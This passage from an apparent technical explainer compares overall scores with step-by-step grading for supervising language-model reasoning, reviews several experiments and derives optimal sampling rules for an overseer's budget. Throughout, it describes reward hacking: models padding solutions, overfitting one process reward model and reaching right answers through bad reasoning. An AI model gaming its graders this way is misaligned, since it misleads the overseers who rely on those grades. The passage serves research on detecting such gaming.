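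With importance weighting, the penalty is 20 points whenever the overseer grades the step, so the expected penalty is 1 point again and the shortcut loses 0.8 points on average. As before, the overseer must flip the coin only after the output is finished. The rule can be public, because knowing that a step has a 5% chance of a grade doesn't help the model avoid the penalty.

The drawback is again noise. The model takes the shortcut without penalty 19 times out of 20 and then receives a penalty 20 times the normal size, which makes training unstable. A developer could cap the penalty to reduce the noise, but a cap of 4 points would lower the expected penalty to 0.2, and the shortcut would break even. Raising the minimum grading rate to 20% would allow a cap of 5 points without weakening the incentive to avoid the shortcut, but it would require four times as many grades on steps that are nearly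 always right.

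## What have experiments with language models and agents found?

Most experiments that compare overall scores with step grades give both methods the same number of solutions or the same amount of training. Step grades take longer to produce, so an overseer with a fixed number of hours needs a comparison that gives both methods the same grading time. Before applying any of these results to that overseer, we have to check what the experiment held equal.

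*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022), an early comparison on school arithmetic problems, found that outcome supervision and process supervision led to similar rates of wrong final answers. Later papers disagree about which was more efficient. Lightman and colleagues write that process supervision needed less data, while Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, describe outcome supervision as the label-efficient method. Both may be right, because outcome supervision with an answer key can use any number of solutions at little cost, whereas process supervision may need fewer solutions but requires paying someone to read each one. Palandye and colleagues add that training only on final answers often produced unreliable reasoning, and that process supervision substantially reduced the reasoning errors.

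### The lead at equal numbers of solutions

Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on harder competition problems. As in their test of convincing wrong answers, a large reward model stood in for the overseer. A small model wrote between 1 and 200 solutions per problem. They then trained small reward models on the same solutions, each with one of three kinds of feedback: the large model's grade for each step, its grade for each whole solution, or a program's check of the final answer. Each small reward model had to pick the best of 500 solutions to each test problem.

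Step grades gave the best results at every number of solutions. Among the reward models trained on 200 solutions per problem, the large model's verdicts worked better than the answer check. One likely reason is that the check passes solutions that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

This comparison used equal numbers of solutions but did not equalize grading time. In the running example, grading all 20 steps takes 22 minutes, about 3.7 times as long as the 6 minutes needed for an overall score. In the time it takes to give 200 overall scores per problem, an overseer could fully grade about 54 solutions per problem. Process supervision therefore keeps its lead at equal grading time only if it does better with 54 solutions per problem than outcome supervision does with 200.

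The published curves don't settle whether process supervision still leads once the higher cost of step grades is counted. Lightman and colleagues plot the curves without listing the values, and they stress the lead at equal numbers of solutions. They also note that a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and that process supervision does better when there is more of it. For small budgets, the higher cost of step grades could therefore cancel the lead.

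The exchange rate also depends on how the overseer works. If they stop at the first error, which takes about 14.8 minutes in the running example, the rate falls from 3.7 to 2.5. Without an answer key, a careful overall verdict takes as long as grading the steps, so the rate is 1 and the lead at equal numbers of solutions also holds for equal amounts of the overseer's time. If a program can check the answers, overall scores take none of the overseer's time, so there is no finite exchange rate.

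Their large-scale experiment is more informative about overseer time, although they didn't design it to measure that. The outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions as the process reward model, but it solved fewer of the test problems (72.4%, compared with 78.2%) and fewer problems from recent science and mathematics exams outside the training data (63.8%, compared with 72.9%). At the running example's rates, ten overall scores take 60 minutes and one fully graded solution takes 22, so grading for the outcome model would have taken about 2.7 times as much overseer time.

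This suggests that the lead can persist at an exchange rate of 3.7 when there is plenty of data, but it doesn't prove it, because the two training sets differed in other ways. The process model's set had many convincing wrong answers, while the outcome model's was a uniform sample.

### When a program grades the steps

Palandye and colleagues trained a very small language model, with half a billion parameters, on the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They used *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), in which the model writes several solutions to the same problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A program computed all the rewards. The outcome reward depended on whether the final answer matched the answer key. The process reward was the share of calculations that matched those in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long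 as the reference.

| Reward | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| Process only | 63.7% |

The experiment used the same amount of training for every reward, with five solutions per problem and 580 updates. No overseer graded anything during training, but the method still relied on human work, because the program could check steps only if a problem came with a worked solution. A developer without worked solutions couldn't use this method, and one who has them could also use them in other ways, such as training the model to imitate them.

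A ten-point lead on 1,319 test problems is too large to be explained by the choice of problems, but each figure appears to come from a single training run. That matters most for the odd result in the third row, where adding a little process reward lowered the model's score by 4.5 points. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards gave conflicting signals, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain the drop.

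The process-only reward also contained some information about outcomes. The last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer, so a model that matched every step would normally get the answer right.

The paper's abstract says that process-only training produced more valid steps and more suitable lengths than outcome-only training, but the reported measurements show the opposite. On 45 test questions, 22% of the process-only model's solutions were logically valid throughout, compared with 40% for outcome-only training and 56% for the untrained model. The process-only solutions also differed most in length from the reference solutions, by an average of 6.5 steps. The mixture with 90% process reward did best, with 60% of its solutions valid.

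The reward may have encouraged this because it averages the scores of the steps. A solution with one wrong step out of four scores 0.75. If the model adds two easy steps that match the reference, the score rises to 0.83, although the mistake is still there. Palandye and colleagues observed the process-only model duplicating steps. If a model can raise its average by padding, grading every step can therefore improve its answers while making its reasoning worse.

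### Signals that aren't grades

An overall score can include more signals without grading individual steps. Sahoo (2025), *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with four rewards. The "hard" reward checked the final answer and gave a small bonus for correct formatting. The "continuous" reward combined closeness to the right answer with rough indicators of quality, such as the text's predictability, its length and whether it contained mathematical symbols. Two hybrid rewards shifted gradually from one of these to the other during training.

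The model solved 40% of test problems after training with the hard reward, 33% with each hybrid and 28% with the continuous reward. With the continuous reward, it quickly improved on the easy indicators but not on correctness, which may explain the low score. However, the test had only 100 problems and each reward had one training run. The standard error of the 7-point gap between the hard reward and each hybrid is almost 7 points, so the hybrids may be no worse than the hard reward.

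Training used the same 1,000 problems and the same number of training steps for all four rewards. Nobody judged whether any reasoning step was right, so the result isn't evidence against grading steps. It suggests that replacing step grades with easier substitutes is risky when a model can satisfy them without reasoning correctly.

### Step grades only where every answer fails

*VeriGate* combines a program's checks of final answers with step grades from a process reward model to address a weakness of GRPO. GRPO reinforces solutions that score above their group's average, so if all the solutions to a problem fail, none is above average and the rewards provide no guidance. If a model writes eight solutions and each has a 5% chance of being right, all eight fail 66% of the time. A model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 46% of the problems in one training set and 83% in a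 harder set. After one pass through the data, the figures were still 40% and 78%.

The method therefore applies a gate. If some of the solutions pass and others fail, it uses only the program's verdicts. If all of them fail, it uses the step grades:

1. The process reward model scores every step of every solution to the problem.
2. Each step gets credit for its own score and those of all the later steps in the same solution.
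3. The method subtracts the average credit over all the steps in the group and divides by the standard deviation.
4. Training reinforces steps with above-average credit and discourages the rest.

For example, three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get credits of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The first step gets the most credit because the scores of both later steps are added to its own.

The tests with and without the gate are the most useful part of the paper. These are simple averages, calculated from the published results of the 1.5-billion-parameter model on six mathematics tests:

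| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Program's verdicts only | 24.8% |
| Step grades multiplied into one score, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Step grades multiplied into one score, only where all solutions fail | 26.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, on every problem | 21.7% |
| Separate credit for each step, only where all solutions fail | 27.8% |

Both uses of the step grades did worse than the program's verdicts alone when there was no gate, but better when there was one. Giving each step separate credit added only about one point to the gated method, so nearly all of the benefit came from restricting where the step grades applied.

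*VeriGate* reports an average improvement of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. Those figures are averages of relative gains, which give a lot of weight to tests with low scores. The larger model's biggest relative gain, 50%, came from solving three problems instead of two on a test of 30. In percentage points, the average gains were 3.0 and 1.6. The paper doesn't give the spread between runs for these results. An improved version of GRPO without step grades averaged 26.6%, only 1.2 points lower.

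The methods used the same training problems, but the gated one also used a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, which is larger than the model being trained. The comparison therefore doesn't hold computation equal, and it doesn't account for the labels used to train the process reward model.

A separate test shows why the ungated scores were so low. On problems that the model almost always failed, *VeriGate* compared the gated method with training directly on the combined step grades. The process reward model used in training gave the directly trained model an average score of 0.51 and the gated model 0.20. A second process reward model, which wasn't used in training, gave the directly trained model 0.03 and the gated model 0.14. The directly trained model had learned to write steps that scored well with one particular grader. The gated method seems to have improved the reasoning by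 the second grader's standard, but it didn't produce more right answers on these problems, where both methods were correct less than 2% of the time.

The paper also proves that its credits resist one kind of gaming, where the model finds a style that adds the same amount to every step's credit. The proof covers the summed credits but not the raw step scores, so some gaming is still possible. A style that adds 0.1 to every raw score adds 1.0 to the credit of a step with nine others after it, but only 0.1 to the credit of the last step. Training would then favour early steps and longer solutions.

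### Checking an agent's actions as it works

Zou and colleagues also measured how a coding agent's success depends on the share of its actions that the verifier checks. As before, a check means choosing among alternative actions while the agent is running, and the agent doesn't learn from the check. The results are therefore direct evidence about where a judgment is useful, but only indirect evidence about which grades to collect for training.

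With one agent on 500 software tasks, the results were:

| Method | Actions checked | Tasks solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Trained small model, scores only | 0.45% | 76.9% | 1.05 |
| Trained small model, writes criteria first | 3.4% | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Untrained small model, gated | 12.6% | 76.9% | 1.20 |
| Untrained small model, every action | 100% | 76.4% | 2.26 |
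| Agent's own model, every action | 100% | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Agent's own model picks one of three finished runs | n/a | 75.9% | 3.50 |

The differences in success are again hard to distinguish from chance, but the differences in cost are much clearer. Checking everything more than doubled the cost without any visible benefit over checking a few actions. Zou and colleagues count the small model as free, so the methods that use it actually cost somewhat more than reported.

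A second agent showed the same pattern. Checking 3.6% of its actions raised its success rate from 72.6% to 74.3% and its cost by 13%, whereas checking all of them left the success rate almost unchanged. This is the fairer test, because Zou and colleagues had chosen the first agent's thresholds partly from results on 202 of the test tasks.

On those 202 tasks, too many checks may have done harm. The agent solved 72.3% of them when the trained model that gives only scores checked about one action in 200, and 67.2% when that model checked every action. With no checks, the agent solved 68.5%, but that figure varied by about 3.5 points between runs. Zou and colleagues suggest that the small model had learned to compare clearly different actions, while the agent's alternatives often differed only slightly. If so, each extra check could have replaced a good action with a worse one.

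The last row of the table is closest to an overall score. Choosing perfectly among three finished runs would have solved 82.2% of the tasks, 6.7 points more than a single run. Choosing with the judge gained only 0.4 points. For the second agent, it gained 1.7 of a possible 8 points. This judge therefore missed most of the potential benefit of overall scores, because it usually failed to identify the successful runs.

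In another variant, Zou and colleagues told the agent that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them diverse. Its success rate fell to about 70%. The request for diversity seems to have disrupted the agent's usual way of working, so the drop doesn't show how an agent would behave if it only knew about the checks.

### Which steps an overseer needs to see

Many of an agent's steps are irrelevant to whether its answer is right. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied 96 runs in which agents used websites to answer questions or complete tasks. Two researchers read every run and marked the steps that a person would need to see to check how the agent reached its result, including search terms, filters and the facts behind the answer. They marked only 297 of the 1,177 steps, or about 3 of the 12 in an average run. The rest were mostly scrolling, loading pages,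 failed attempts and abandoned searches.

The researchers agreed well on which steps mattered, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. The work took about 20 hours, or roughly a minute per step, the same time the running example uses for grading a step.

If an overseer knew in advance which quarter of the steps to read, grading a 20-step run would take 7 minutes instead of 22. But the researchers read everything to find those steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a language model pick out the relevant web pages. It found 86% of them, so an overseer who relied on it would miss about one relevant page in seven. Of the pages it picked, 80% were relevant.

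They then tested whether seeing the selected pages helps people. Fourteen participants checked agents' answers, half of which were wrong, and corrected those they thought were mistaken. Correct checks took an average of 130 seconds when participants saw the selected pages live with the evidence highlighted, and 168 seconds when they had only the answer, source links and a log of the agent's actions. Participants were right in 46 of 56 cases with the selected pages and 42 of 56 without, a difference that chance could easily produce. The study is unusual in measuring human time, but participants were checking final answers, and their judgments were not used to train a model.

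A step that isn't needed to check the answer can still deserve a bad grade. For example, Zhang and colleagues excluded failed attempts, so if an agent gives up on a blocked page after one try and settles for a worse source, their rule leaves out the step with the mistake. The rule suits an overseer who wants to verify a result, but training better habits would also require looking at some of the other steps.

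### How well do graders agree?

In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had people judge both the outcome and the process of 106 agent runs, with at least two people judging each run. They judged the outcome by whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the process by how well the agent had worked given obstacles outside its control, such as a login page for which it had no password.

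| | Agreement between people (kappa) | Agreement between people and the automatic verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Process | 0.36 to 0.45 | 0.43 |

People agreed less about process than about outcome, and the automatic verifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. To judge process, annotators scored the whole run against a list of criteria rather than grading each step, and the researchers counted a score of at least 0.8 as a success. Two people who gave 0.78 and 0.82 would count as disagreeing, so the cut-off may explain part of the low agreement.

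People also miss problems in long runs. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome judgments, nearly always from success to failure, because the verifier had pointed out a problem they had missed. Some annotators may simply have deferred to the verifier.

Better instructions can reduce disagreement. Rosset and colleagues estimate that good criteria alone accounted for about half of their verifier's gain in agreement with people. These criteria were specific, didn't overlap and didn't add requirements the user never stated. Rosset and colleagues also tried not to count one early mistake again under every later criterion, which is the opposite of failing every step that depends on an error.

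Overall scores from a model can be much worse than this. On the same 106 runs, an older automatic judge passed 60% of the runs that people had failed. The new verifier passed 8% of them, but it also failed 31% of the runs that people had passed.

### What noisy grades are worth

A simple model, which is an original calculation, shows how disagreement reduces the value of a grade. Suppose half of the work is good and each grader is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. Two graders then agree with probability $1-2e(1-e)$, which gives a kappa of

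$$\kappa = (1-2e)^2 .$$

The errors also shrink the measured difference between good and bad methods. If one method passes 60% of the time and another 40%, graders who are wrong 20% of the time will report 56% and 44%. An error rate of $e$ shrinks the difference by a factor of $1-2e$ and multiplies the number of grades needed to detect it by about $1/(1-2e)^2$. In this model, a noisy grade is worth a fraction $\kappa = (1-2e)^2$ of a perfect one.

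With a kappa of 0.55, near the middle of the range for outcome judgments, it takes 1.8 grades to match a perfect one. With a kappa of 0.40, as for process judgments, it takes 2.5. The 110 hours in the running example is enough time for 1,100 overall scores or 6,000 step grades on fully graded outputs. At these kappas, they would be worth about 605 perfect overall scores or 2,400 perfect step grades, so noise would reduce the ratio of step grades to overall scores from 5.5 to 4.0. Real step grades may be more or less reliable than these process judgments, which were of whole runs.

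Noisy grading does more harm when errors are rare. If 5% of steps are wrong and the overseer misjudges 10% of all steps, a 20-step output gets on average 0.9 correct marks of "wrong" and 1.9 false ones. A flawless output gets no false marks only 12% of the time. A learner that penalized every marked step would mostly penalize correct ones. Rechecking the marked steps would add only about 3 minutes per output.

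More grades help only if their errors are independent. Collecting more grades from the same process reward model only reinforces its mistakes.

### The comparison nobody has made

None of these experiments compares overall scores, grades on random steps and grades on uncertain steps using the same amount of human time. The controlled comparison by Lightman and colleagues tested overall scores against grades on every step, with equal numbers of solutions and a model as the overseer. ActPRM compared random selection with selection by uncertainty, but it selected whole solutions rather than steps, and a model again did the grading. How much an hour of an overseer's time improves a model is therefore unknown for all three methods.

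## How should a fixed budget be divided between overall scores, random steps and uncertain steps?

Without a direct comparison, an overseer has to work out a division from how much of the budget each grade uses and how accurate the model's predictions are. The best division also depends on what the grades are for, such as estimating the average quality of a model's outputs, training a process reward model, or improving the way the model writes.

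A grade on a routine step counts as much as any other in an estimate of the error rate but may be useless for training. Of these aims, only estimation has an exact theory, so it is a good starting point.

The developer must first decide what "average quality" means, because a model can average few bad steps per output and still rarely produce an output with none. If the developer cares about the share of outputs that pass, overall scores measure it directly. With the running example's 1,100 scores, an estimated pass rate of 70% would have a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. Grades on sampled steps are better for estimating the average number of bad steps per output, which is the target in most of what follows.

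### Predicted grades plus corrections

Suppose a process reward model has predicted a grade for every step, at no cost to the overseer. Simply adding up the predictions would give an estimate with no sampling noise, but with all of the model's mistakes in it. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, keep the predictions and correct them with a sample of real labels. Applied to steps, their estimator of the number of bad steps in an output is

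$$\hat L=\sum_k\left(p_k+(\ell_k-p_k)\,\frac{\xi_k}{\pi_k}\right).$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability that step $k$ is bad, and $\ell_k$ is 1 if it is bad and 0 if it isn't. The overseer grades the step with probability $\pi_k$, and $\xi_k$ is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The formula corrects predictions as the earlier estimate for slowly changing losses does. Since $\xi_k/\pi_k$ is 1 on average, each term equals $\ell_k$ on average, even if the prediction is poor.

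Bad predictions make the estimate noisier instead. With a separate coin flip for each step, the expected squared error is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi_k}-1\right),\qquad \sigma_k^2=\mathbb E\big[(\ell_k-p_k)^2\big].$$

The quantity $\sigma_k$ is the typical size of the prediction error. If the predicted probability $p_k$ is right, $\sigma_k^2$ equals $p_k(1-p_k)$, so $\sigma_k$ is 0.5 when $p_k$ is 50% and 0.14 when $p_k$ is 2%.

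### How often to grade each step

Let $c_k$ be the cost of grading step $k$, and suppose the overseer can spend $C$ on an output. The task is to make $\sum\sigma_k^2/\pi_k$ as small as possible while keeping $\sum c_k\pi_k$ equal to $C$. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi_k$ to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the budget, gives

$$-\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\pi_k^2}+\lambda c_k=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_k\propto\frac{\sigma_k}{\sqrt{c_k}} .$$

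The chance of grading a step should be proportional to its typical prediction error divided by the square root of the time it takes to grade. If all steps take equally long, a step with a 50% predicted chance of being wrong should have about 3.6 times the chance of being graded as one with a 2% chance. If the uncertain step takes four times as long to grade, that ratio halves to 1.8. If the formula gives a step a probability above 1, the overseer always grades that step and recalculates the probabilities for the others.

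Survey statisticians have long used this rule to decide how many people to interview in each group, or *stratum*, of a population. Wright (2016), in *Two Optimal Exact Sample Allocation Algorithms*, gives the formula that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which makes each group's sample proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its answers. The version with costs divides that product by the square root of the cost per interview. Kadane (2005), in *Optimal Dynamic Sample Allocation Among Strata*, credits earlier versions to Tschuprow and Kowalsky in the 1920s and to Gram in 1883. Zrnic and Candès replace the standard deviation of the answers with that of a predictive model's errors.

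In some of their experiments, they report needing more than 80% fewer labels than a method that uses no predictions. But the labels in those experiments were for whole items, such as survey responses, not for the steps of an argument.

### An example with four grades per output

In this example, which is an original calculation, an overseer wants to estimate the number of bad steps in a given set of outputs. Each output has 20 steps. The process reward model gives four of them a 50% chance of being bad and the other sixteen a 2% chance. The overseer can grade four steps per output on average. Every grade uses the same amount of the budget, and for now we assume that reading uses none.

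If the overseer grades every step with probability 0.2 and ignores the predictions, the variance is 9.28 per output. Using the predictions lowers it to

$$(4\times0.25+16\times0.0196)\times4=5.25 .$$

The optimal rule grades each uncertain step with probability 0.47 and each confident step with probability 0.13, which lowers the variance further to 3.18. It still gives slightly more than half of its four grades (2.1 on average) to confident steps, because there are sixteen of them and together they contribute about as much uncertainty as the four uncertain ones.

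Suppose the overseer grades two uncertain steps, one good and one bad, and two confident steps, both good. The predictions add up to 2.32 bad steps. The corrections for the uncertain steps cancel, and each good confident step lowers the estimate by 0.15, so the final estimate is 2.02. If one of the confident steps had been bad, it would have added 7.42 instead, and the estimate would have been 9.6. That is far too high for this output, but it makes up for similar errors the overseer missed in others.

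An overseer might prefer to grade exactly the four uncertain steps and trust the model about the rest. If the 2% figure is right, this looks much the best, with an expected squared error of only 0.31. But suppose the true error rate of the confident steps is 7%. The overseer then misses an average of $16\times0.05=0.8$ bad steps per output, and grading more outputs doesn't help:

| Plan | Chance for an uncertain step | Chance for a confident step | Squared error for one output, if 2% is right | Squared error of the average over $n$ outputs, if the truth is 7% |
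|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 20% | 5.25 | $8.33/n$ |
| Optimal for the predictions | 47% | 13% | 3.18 | $8.23/n$ |
| Halfway between these two | 34% | 17% | 3.55 | $7.41/n$ |
| Uncertain steps only | 100% | 0% | 0.31 | $0.64+1.04/n$ |

The optimal rule, which mixes grades of both kinds, has a lower error than grading only uncertain steps once there are about 12 outputs, or about 15 if the aim is to estimate the model's long-run average instead of the average in these outputs. Over 1,100 outputs, the typical error is 0.09 bad steps per output with the optimal rule and 0.80 with only uncertain steps graded. Grading only uncertain steps is therefore a reasonable gamble for an overseer with ten outputs, but not for one with a thousand.

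At 7%, however, the optimal rule is only slightly better than uniform grading, because it was optimized for predictions that turned out to be wrong. Compared with the optimal rule, the halfway plan has about 12% more variance when the predictions are right and about 10% less when they are this far off. Zrnic and Candès use the same half-and-half mix as their default when the model is still learning from the labels. *Optimizing a mixed allocation*, from Statistics Canada, studies a similar compromise in surveys, where one half is also the usual choice, and proves that small departures from the best mix make little difference.

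Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that targeting with poor uncertainty estimates gave noisier results than uniform sampling. One of their tests used the confidence that GPT-4o stated in its own answers. The model was often overconfident, so some items had a tiny chance of being checked, and a mistake on one of them received an enormous weight. Their method calculates the mix of targeted and uniform sampling with the lowest variance, while allowing for the error estimates to be wrong by a limited amount. In their experiments, this mix was essentially never worse than either kind of sampling alone. The proof that it can't be worse assumes plenty of data and accurate error estimates.

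### Adding reading time

In the running example, reading an output takes 2 minutes and grading a step takes 1 minute, so giving an output four grades takes 6 minutes and the 6,600-minute budget covers 1,100 outputs. Since the overseer reads each output only once, it may be better to read fewer outputs and grade more steps in each.

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) solves a problem of the same form. An evaluator buys a cheap, weak rating of every item and chooses which items also get an expensive one. Under the optimal rule, the chance of buying the expensive rating is proportional to the weak rating's expected error, up to a threshold above which the evaluator always buys it. The same calculation applies to the steps of an opened output if reading time replaces the price of the weak rating.

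For the 20-step example, the best plan is to open about half of the outputs at random, and in each of those grade all four uncertain steps and 34% of the others. An opened output then takes about 11.5 minutes. All the plans below use the same 6,600 minutes on a set of 1,100 outputs, with predictions available for every step in the set:

| Plan | Outputs opened | Steps graded in each | Variance per output, if 2% is right | Same, if the truth is 7% |
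|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps in every output | 1,100 | 4 | 5.25 | 8.33 |
| Earlier optimal rule in every output | 1,100 | 4 | 3.18 | 8.23 |
| Every step of random outputs | 300 | 20 | 3.50 | 7.15 |
| Uncertain steps and 34% of the rest, in random outputs | 575 | 9.5 | 2.35 | 6.42 |

Counting reading time changes the ranking of the plans. Full grading now beats grading four random steps in every output by a wide margin and comes close to the earlier optimal rule. In the same total time, the overseer can give about 5,450 grades under the best plan, compared with 4,400 if they open every output. These figures assume that prediction errors on different steps are independent given the error rates. If the process reward model is much too optimistic about some outputs and much too pessimistic about others, opening more outputs becomes more valuable, for the same reasons that favoured separate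 coin flips over whole-output grading earlier.

### Scoring everything and then grading the failures

An overseer can also use overall scores to decide which outputs to grade step by step. Suppose they score every output, 30% fail, and they then grade all 20 steps of each failure. Scoring takes 6 minutes per output and step grading adds an average of $0.3\times20=6$ minutes, for a total of 12, compared with 22 for grading every step of every output. The budget then covers 550 outputs, including 165 failures graded in full. Grading every step of every output would cover 300 outputs, including only 90 failures.

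The saving is larger if a program checks the answers, because the overseer then opens only the failures. This takes an average of 6.6 minutes per output, so the overseer can grade 300 outputs. If there is nothing to check the answers against, scoring first saves little or nothing.

The design's weakness is that it never finds a bad step in an output that passes. Suppose failing outputs average 3 bad steps with a standard deviation of 1.5, and passing ones average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The true average is then 1.11 bad steps per output. An overseer who grades only failures finds 0.90 of these and misses 0.21, or 19% of the total.

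Grading a random share of the passing outputs fixes this, with each one weighted by the inverse of its chance:

| Plan | Minutes per output | Outputs covered | Failures fully graded | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade every output | 22 | 300 | 90 | 0.091 |
| All failures, no passes | 12 | 550 | 165 | no valid estimate |
| All failures, 10% of passes | 13.4 | 492 | 148 | 0.098 |
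| 65% of failures, 25% of passes | 13.4 | 492 | 96 | 0.085 |

The plan that grades all failures and a tenth of the passes gives a slightly worse estimate than using no overall scores, because it samples the passing outputs so thinly that each bad step found in one counts as ten. The last plan takes the same time and gives the most precise estimate. It is close to the 66% and 27% that the rule of Angelopoulos and colleagues gives for these numbers. An overseer who wants located errors for training would still prefer the plan that grades all failures, since it grades about 50% more of them than the last plan.

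The savings from mixing cheap and expensive ratings vary considerably. Angelopoulos and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Claude 2.1, using a small model for the cheap ratings and the majority verdict of ten evaluations by a larger model for the expensive ones. Their method needed about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision when they could set it up with data from other models. The gain was smaller when it had to learn its settings from the first 200 examples. On most of the data, choosing items by uncertainty was only slightly better than choosing them at random at the best fixed rate. Much of the saving came from combining the two kinds of rating, which an overseer can do without trusting the uncertainty estimates.

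### If the aim is to train a process reward model

Zrnic and Candès extend their estimator from averages to fitted models. For each item, they compute the training loss under the predicted label and, when they have the true label, add a correction weighted by $1/\pi$. On average, the total equals the loss under the true labels, so the fitted model approaches the one that full labelling would give. The best sampling rule also includes a factor for how strongly an item affects the coefficient of interest, so uncertain steps with unusual features should be graded more often than uncertain steps with common ones.

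This theory covers simple models such as linear and logistic regression, where the loss is convex and so has no misleading local minima. A process reward model is a large neural network, and even for simpler models, *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that corrected losses can stop being convex. In the example, a graded confident step has a weight of 7.6 on its true grade and −6.6 on its predicted one, so training would push the network hard away from its own prediction. Weighting the graded steps by $1/\pi$ and leaving out the others avoids negative weights, but some weights would still be large.

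ActPRM uses no such weights. Duan and colleagues take a plain average of the loss over the solutions their model selects, and still beat random selection. They wanted a better predictor, which doesn't require the sample to represent all the steps.

There are two more reasons not to copy the estimation rule. It uses many grades on ambiguous steps, which affect the total but add little to the training of a process reward model. It also ignores repetition, since the hundredth example of an error counts as much as the first in an error rate.

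Overall scores are useful mainly for finding outputs to grade. Lightman and colleagues, for example, used them to look for convincing wrong answers. Splitting the step grades evenly between random and uncertain steps is then a reasonable start, though no experiment has established the best share. The developer can also keep some of the random steps' grades out of training and use them to test the process reward model.

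### If the aim is to improve the model's behaviour

A developer can use the estimated number of bad steps as a penalty in training. An error that the process reward model confidently scores as correct then still adds one full bad step to the penalty on average, as with the weighted penalty for a shortcut. This can fail if the training method caps rewards or divides them by their spread within a group.

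Noise is a bigger problem for training than for estimation. In the example, the real number of bad steps varies between outputs with a standard deviation of 1.15, while the sampling error for one output has a standard deviation of 1.78. Most of the difference between two outputs' rewards would come from sampling error. These errors mostly average out over a thousand outputs, but a training method that compares eight solutions to the same problem would often reinforce the wrong ones.

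The rule also ignores whether a grade can change anything. It would grade an uncertain step even if every solution has to include that step in the same form, and even on problems where overall scores already teach the model enough. For example, if each solution passes 70% of the time, a group of eight contains both passes and failures 94% of the time. A sensible division uses overall scores for problems with mixed results and reserves step grades for problems where nearly every output fails or where passing outputs often contain bad reasoning.

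The division should change as the model improves. Emadi proposes starting with a reward for the number of correct steps, which is easier to learn from, and gradually moving to one that requires every step to be correct. The overseer could likewise start with mostly step grades and shift towards overall scores as more outputs become flawless.

### A procedure

1. **Run a pilot.** In the running example, a tenth of the budget is 660 minutes. The overseer could give 20 random outputs an overall score and then grade all their steps, which takes 26 minutes each, and grade five random steps in each of another 20, which takes 7. This produces 500 step grades, about 400 of them on steps that the process reward model was confident about.

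2. **Estimate the costs.** The pilot varies the number of steps per output so that the overseer can separate reading from grading. If 20 step grades take 20 minutes once the score is done, each takes 1. If five grades on a new output take 7 minutes, reading takes 2, and since an overall score took 6 in total, the scoring itself takes 4. Uncertain steps need their own timing, because they may well take longer.

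3. **Estimate the prediction errors.** The overseer groups the steps by predicted probability and measures the squared error in each group. With a true error rate of 7%, the pilot would turn up about 28 bad steps among the 400 confident ones, instead of the 8 that the predictions implied. That is far too many to be chance, even if errors cluster in a few outputs. Each group needs at least two grades, as Wright points out, because a single one can't show any variation.

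4. **Allocate the rest.** For estimation, the overseer uses the rule with costs and then checks whether opening fewer outputs would do better. For training, they adjust the result by hand: fewer grades on disputed or repetitive steps, and more where the model has a real choice.

5. **Keep a random share.** Every step needs some recorded chance of a grade, including steps in outputs that pass and in outputs where the model is confident throughout. Halfway between uniform and targeted is a good default until the pilot or later grades justify something else. The overseer should draw the sample only after the outputs are finished.

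6. **Grade in waves and re-estimate.** In the example, correcting the 2% prediction to 7% after the pilot changes the optimal chances to 33% and 17% and lowers the variance from 8.23 to 7.21. Li, Zrnic and Candès saw their best mix move from nearly uniform towards targeted as they gathered more data on the errors. Each grade keeps the probability that applied when the overseer drew it, even if later waves use different ones.

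Sometimes the overseer doesn't know how long the money or the graders will last. Kadane faced this in a government audit, where his cost estimates could have been wrong by a factor of five. He solved it by putting the items of each group in random order and always taking the next item from the group where it would reduce the variance most per unit of cost. The overseer can stop anywhere on such a list and still have the best allocation for what they have spent, provided that the results don't influence when they stop. Only the ratios between costs matter, so the list still works if everything takes twice as long as planned. It is also worth spending any money left over. In Wright's example with a budget of \$55, the simplest method stopped at \$54, and spending the last dollar on the cheapest group lowered the variance by about 5%.

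Several signs suggest that the division is wrong:

- Random grades find clearly more errors among confident steps than the process reward model predicts. The overseer should move grades from uncertain steps to random ones and recalibrate the predictions.
- A handful of grades accounts for most of the estimate. Their chances of selection were too small, and the minimum rate should rise.
- A second grader often disagrees about the uncertain steps. More grades of the same kind won't settle them, but clearer instructions might.
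- The process reward model improves on targeted steps but not on random ones that it never trained on. The targeted grades are probably too alike.
- Predicted grades improve during training while the corrected error rate stays the same. The model may be learning to satisfy the process reward model, and the overseer needs more random grades on its newest outputs.
- Overall scores rise but random grades find as many bad steps as before. The model is reaching more right answers without reasoning any better, and some of the time spent on overall scores should go to steps in outputs that pass.
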